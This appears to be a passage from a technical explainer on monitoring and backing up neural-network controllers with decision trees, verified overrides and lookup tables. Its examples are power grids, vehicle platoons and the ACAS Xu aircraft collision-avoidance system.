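As in testing, comparing the two policies can't reveal a mistake that the tree copied from the network. Higher fidelity reduces false alarms but makes this problem worse, because a perfect copy would never raise an alarm. A tree trained directly on reward is less likely to share the network's mistakes, but it will probably disagree with the network more often, since two good policies can relieve the same overload in different ways. Even an independently trained tree can share faults that come from using the same sensors, simulator or reward.

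An automatic fallback also needs a safe action to take. Doing nothing is not a safe default on an overloaded grid, and by the time the two policies disagree, the tree may no longer be able to prevent a blackout. The method of Zhu and colleagues avoids acting too late by overriding the network while the program can still keep the system safe, whereas a simple disagreement trigger does not guarantee that the override will come in time.

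Switching between two controllers can cause trouble even if each works well alone. Suppose the tree relieves line A by splitting the busbars at substation 5, while the network keeps those joined and splits the ones at substation 7. If control alternates between them, each may reverse the other's changes and wear out the breakers. In the eight-car platoon, the network often made another unsafe choice immediately after a correction, so the program had to intervene several times in a row. The engineer can leave the backup in control until the system is well away from danger, although this reduces performance somewhat. The return to the network also needs testing, because the backup may have led the system into states that were rare in the network's training.

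### Aircraft collision avoidance

In ACAS Xu, the network is the student, and its teacher is a set of tables that engineers calculated in advance. For each situation, the tables give the expected cost of five commands: no turn, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) reports that the tables take up over 2 gigabytes, which is too large for older aircraft computers, while the 45 networks that approximate them take up about 3 megabytes.

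Like many distilled trees, the networks do worse in critical states. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, compared five of them with the tables. The networks matched the tables in 92% to 99% of situations where no turn was necessary, but in only 57% to 70% of those where the aircraft had to turn. Some of these mismatches may be fairly harmless, such as a strong left turn in place of a weak one. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a network is competent in emergencies.

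Hybrid designs keep part of the table. Christensen and colleagues describe an earlier design that divided the possible encounters into 304,000 boxes, for fixed aircraft speeds and a single time setting. For each box, a verification program checked whether the network's command always agreed with the table. If the program could not confirm this, the design stored the table's entry for that box. In flight, the system uses the stored entry if there is one and the network otherwise.

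The stored entries took up at most 162 kilobytes, against at least 122 megabytes for the network. In the newer vertical system of Christensen and colleagues, the stored table takes up more space than the network. A less accurate network can be just as safe in this design, but it needs a larger table.

An engineer could divide a power grid's states between a tree and a network in the same way. The tree would act wherever a program had shown that it matches the network, and the network would act everywhere else. The combined controller would behave exactly like the network, and most of its decisions would have a readable reason. But the network would probably handle emergencies, so those decisions would not.

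For ACAS Xu, the compromise may be unnecessary. Boniol and colleagues converted the tables into decision diagrams, which resemble trees except that identical branches merge. The diagrams give exactly the same command as the tables in every listed situation. Each takes 1.8 to 2.8 megabytes, compared with 944 for the original table. They are smaller partly because they leave out the costs of the commands, so they can't handle encounters with several aircraft at once, where the system has to combine those costs. They are also unreadable, with 483,638 nodes in one case, but verification programs can check them efficiently.

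Those checks uncovered a possible fault in the original tables. Researchers had earlier proposed ten properties that the system should have and had verified them on some of the networks, but four of the ten failed in at least one table. The tables may be wrong in those situations, or the properties may be too broad. Comparing a network with its table can't settle which, because a network that matched the table perfectly would fail the same properties.

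### Facts about the plant

The choice depends largely on the plant, meaning the physical system under control:

| Fact about the plant | What it favors |
|---|---|
| A readable tree does nearly as well in closed loop, including in staged emergencies | Running the tree alone |
| The network performs much better, and the difference matters in money or safety | Keeping the network, with a check on its actions |
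| An accurate model exists, and a simple program can provably keep the plant safe | A verified override |
| The plant has a safe condition that it can reach quickly from any state | An automatic fallback |
| Operators have time to investigate a warning | A disagreement alarm |
| Frequent switching damages equipment | A single controller, or long delays before control changes hands |

A data center may be able to run its cooling at full power while someone investigates an alarm, so it can tolerate many false alarms. An aircraft can't stop in midair, and a wrong turn can cause the collision the system should prevent, so the aircraft needs a controller whose commands engineers have checked in advance.

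A power grid is a harder case because it has too many measurements for a complete proof and no condition that is always safe, but five minutes is enough time to simulate a proposed switch before carrying it out. If a readable tree handles the staged emergencies about as well as the network, the engineer should run the tree, because operators can then see the actual reason for every action. If the tree does clearly worse and repairs don't help, the network should stay in control, with each switch simulated first and a tested backup for those that fail the simulation.
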